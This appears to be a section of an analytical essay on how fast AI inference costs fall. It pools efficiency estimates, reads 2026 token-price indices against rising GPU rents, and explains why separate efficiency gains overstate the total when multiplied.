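Tadepalli needed a single rate of efficiency progress for a model of whether AI research could accelerate itself. No existing estimate measured exactly that rate, so he took a weighted average of four. He gave half the weight to the price-based remainder because it was the only one that concerns inference.

| Estimate | Yearly rate in logarithms | Cost divided each year by | Weight |
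|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight prices after hardware, GPQA Diamond | 1.17 | 3.2 | 1/2 |
| Training compute for language models (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 0.99 | 2.7 | 1/6 |
| Training compute for image classifiers | 0.92 | 2.5 | 1/6 |
| Retraining experiments, only gains that don't grow with scale | 0.09 | 1.1 | 1/6 |

The average rate is 2.5-fold a year (0.92 in natural-log units), with a range of 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. In Tadepalli's simulations, uncertainty about this rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

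Pooling the estimates makes the result less dependent on any one study, but the average doesn't independently confirm the threefold rate, because that rate has half the weight. The weights are also a matter of judgement. Leaving out the lowest estimate, which by design excludes the largest gains found in the retraining experiments, would raise the average to 3.0. A twofold to fourfold rate per year for everything except chips and markups seems reasonable for the period up to 2025, though the data don't rule out values well outside that range.

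### The test of 2026

In 2026 token prices fell while chip-hour prices rose, so cheaper chip-hours cannot explain the fall. The lower token prices must have come from more tokens per chip-hour, a smaller markup or a change in which tokens people buy.

Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* averages the prices of open and closed models, weighted by use. Phillips (2026) reports in *The AI boom has a new complication* that the index peaked at $2.07 per million tokens in late May and had fallen to $0.79 by 14 November and $0.65 by 21 November. A separate index from Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, covers what businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic. By October it was 48% below its February peak of $1.22.

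EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average token price fell 39% in a month while GPU rents rose 4.4% for the A100, 6.7% for the H100 and 10.9% for the B200. For a company renting B200s, causes other than rent together had to contribute a factor of 1.109 ÷ 0.61, or about 1.8.

Switching to newer chips wouldn't have helped renters much either. Silicon Data put the H100 at $3.10 an hour on its November page and the B200 at $6.94. The B200 cost 2.2 times as much and read its memory 2.4 times as fast, so a dollar bought only about 7% more memory bandwidth. The B200 has other advantages, such as 4-bit arithmetic. Estimates of rental prices vary with the method. In mid-October an index of actual transactions gave $2.74 for an H100, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge,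 With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

**Price cuts** contributed. The three largest AI laboratories lowered prices within weeks of each other in the summer, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80%. No company's costs fall that much overnight, though a sudden cut may pass on savings that have built up for months. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that between 1 August and early September the average price businesses paid fell 38% at OpenAI and 22% at Anthropic.

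Customers also moved to cheaper models. On Ramp's platform, the share of usage going to frontier models fell from about 53% in early August to 45% in September. With each model's price unchanged, that shift could have lowered the average price by at most 15%, even if the cheaper models had been free, so the shift can't explain most of the fall in those weeks.

Open-weight models had little direct effect on Ramp's index, which covers only OpenAI and Anthropic. Roytburg adds that 3.6% of the businesses on the platform used open or Chinese models. Open-weight models may still have put pressure on the two companies' prices, and Silicon Data's broader index includes them.

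Longer agent sessions lower the average price in another way, because providers charge much less for text they have already processed. Suppose cached input costs a tenth of the normal price. If its share of all input rises from 50% to 80%, the average price of an input token falls by 49%, even though list prices stay the same. Part of this fall is a real saving, since the chips do less work per token.

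DeepSeek-V4-Pro's output on the GB300 rose fivefold between April and June through software gains, which would outweigh any of these rent increases. But that was one new model on one chip, and software is unlikely to have improved 1.8-fold across the market in a single month. Price cuts and changes in what people bought probably explain most of the November fall, while earlier software gains let providers afford the lower prices.

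**Selling below cost** is harder to establish. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) argues that the industry's costs exceed what it can charge by a growing amount. The two price trends can't show this without a figure for tokens per chip-hour. In DeepSeek's 2025 accounts, each chip processed nearly 18 million prompt and answer tokens an hour. At $0.65 per million, that would bring in about $11.60 an hour, well above the $3.10 rent for an H100. But a large closed model would process far fewer tokens, and the rent excludes research, training and staff. Some companies may well be losing money, but a low token price doesn't prove that they lose it on each answer.

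Cheaper tokens may have helped push rents up, because people used many more of them. In November, paid token use rose 79%, while spending rose 8%, compared with 40% in October. Among Ramp's customers, spending was already flat in August and September as usage grew. Chip owners benefit when customers need more computing, but model sellers gain little if lower prices cancel out the extra volume.

### Why separate gains don't multiply

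Multiplying the best results for chips, algorithms, quantisation and serving software would give a far larger price fall than any on record. The same overestimate appeared on a small scale in the retraining experiments, where the combined gain was about a third of the product of the separate gains.

Two studies may count the same gain under different names. Suppose a new chip is twice as fast as the old one in 16-bit arithmetic, and twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. Its maker advertises a fourfold gain by comparing the new chip's 8-bit speed with the old chip's 16-bit speed. A quantisation study on the new chip then reports a twofold gain from switching to 8 bits. Multiplying the two figures gives an eightfold gain, but the actual gain is fourfold because both figures include the switch to 8 bits.

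Weak baselines also inflate the product. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that a data-centre chip handling 64 questions at once gave 11 to 20 times as much accuracy per joule as one handling a single question. A commercial service that already batches its requests can't get that improvement again.

Finally, two methods may relieve the same bottleneck, so multiplying their separate gains can overstate the total. In the earlier H100 example, the chip reads 30 gigabytes of weights per pass and 0.4 gigabytes of cache per user. Halving the size of the weights makes the chip 1.97 times as fast for one user, and batching 64 users raises its output 35-fold. Multiplying these gains gives 69, but doing both raises output only 48-fold, because batching already spreads the time spent reading the weights over many users.

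The order of the calculation then affects each share even when gains are measured in logarithms. Halving the weights contributes a factor of 1.97 (18% of the total gain) if it comes before batching and 1.37 (8%) if it comes after.
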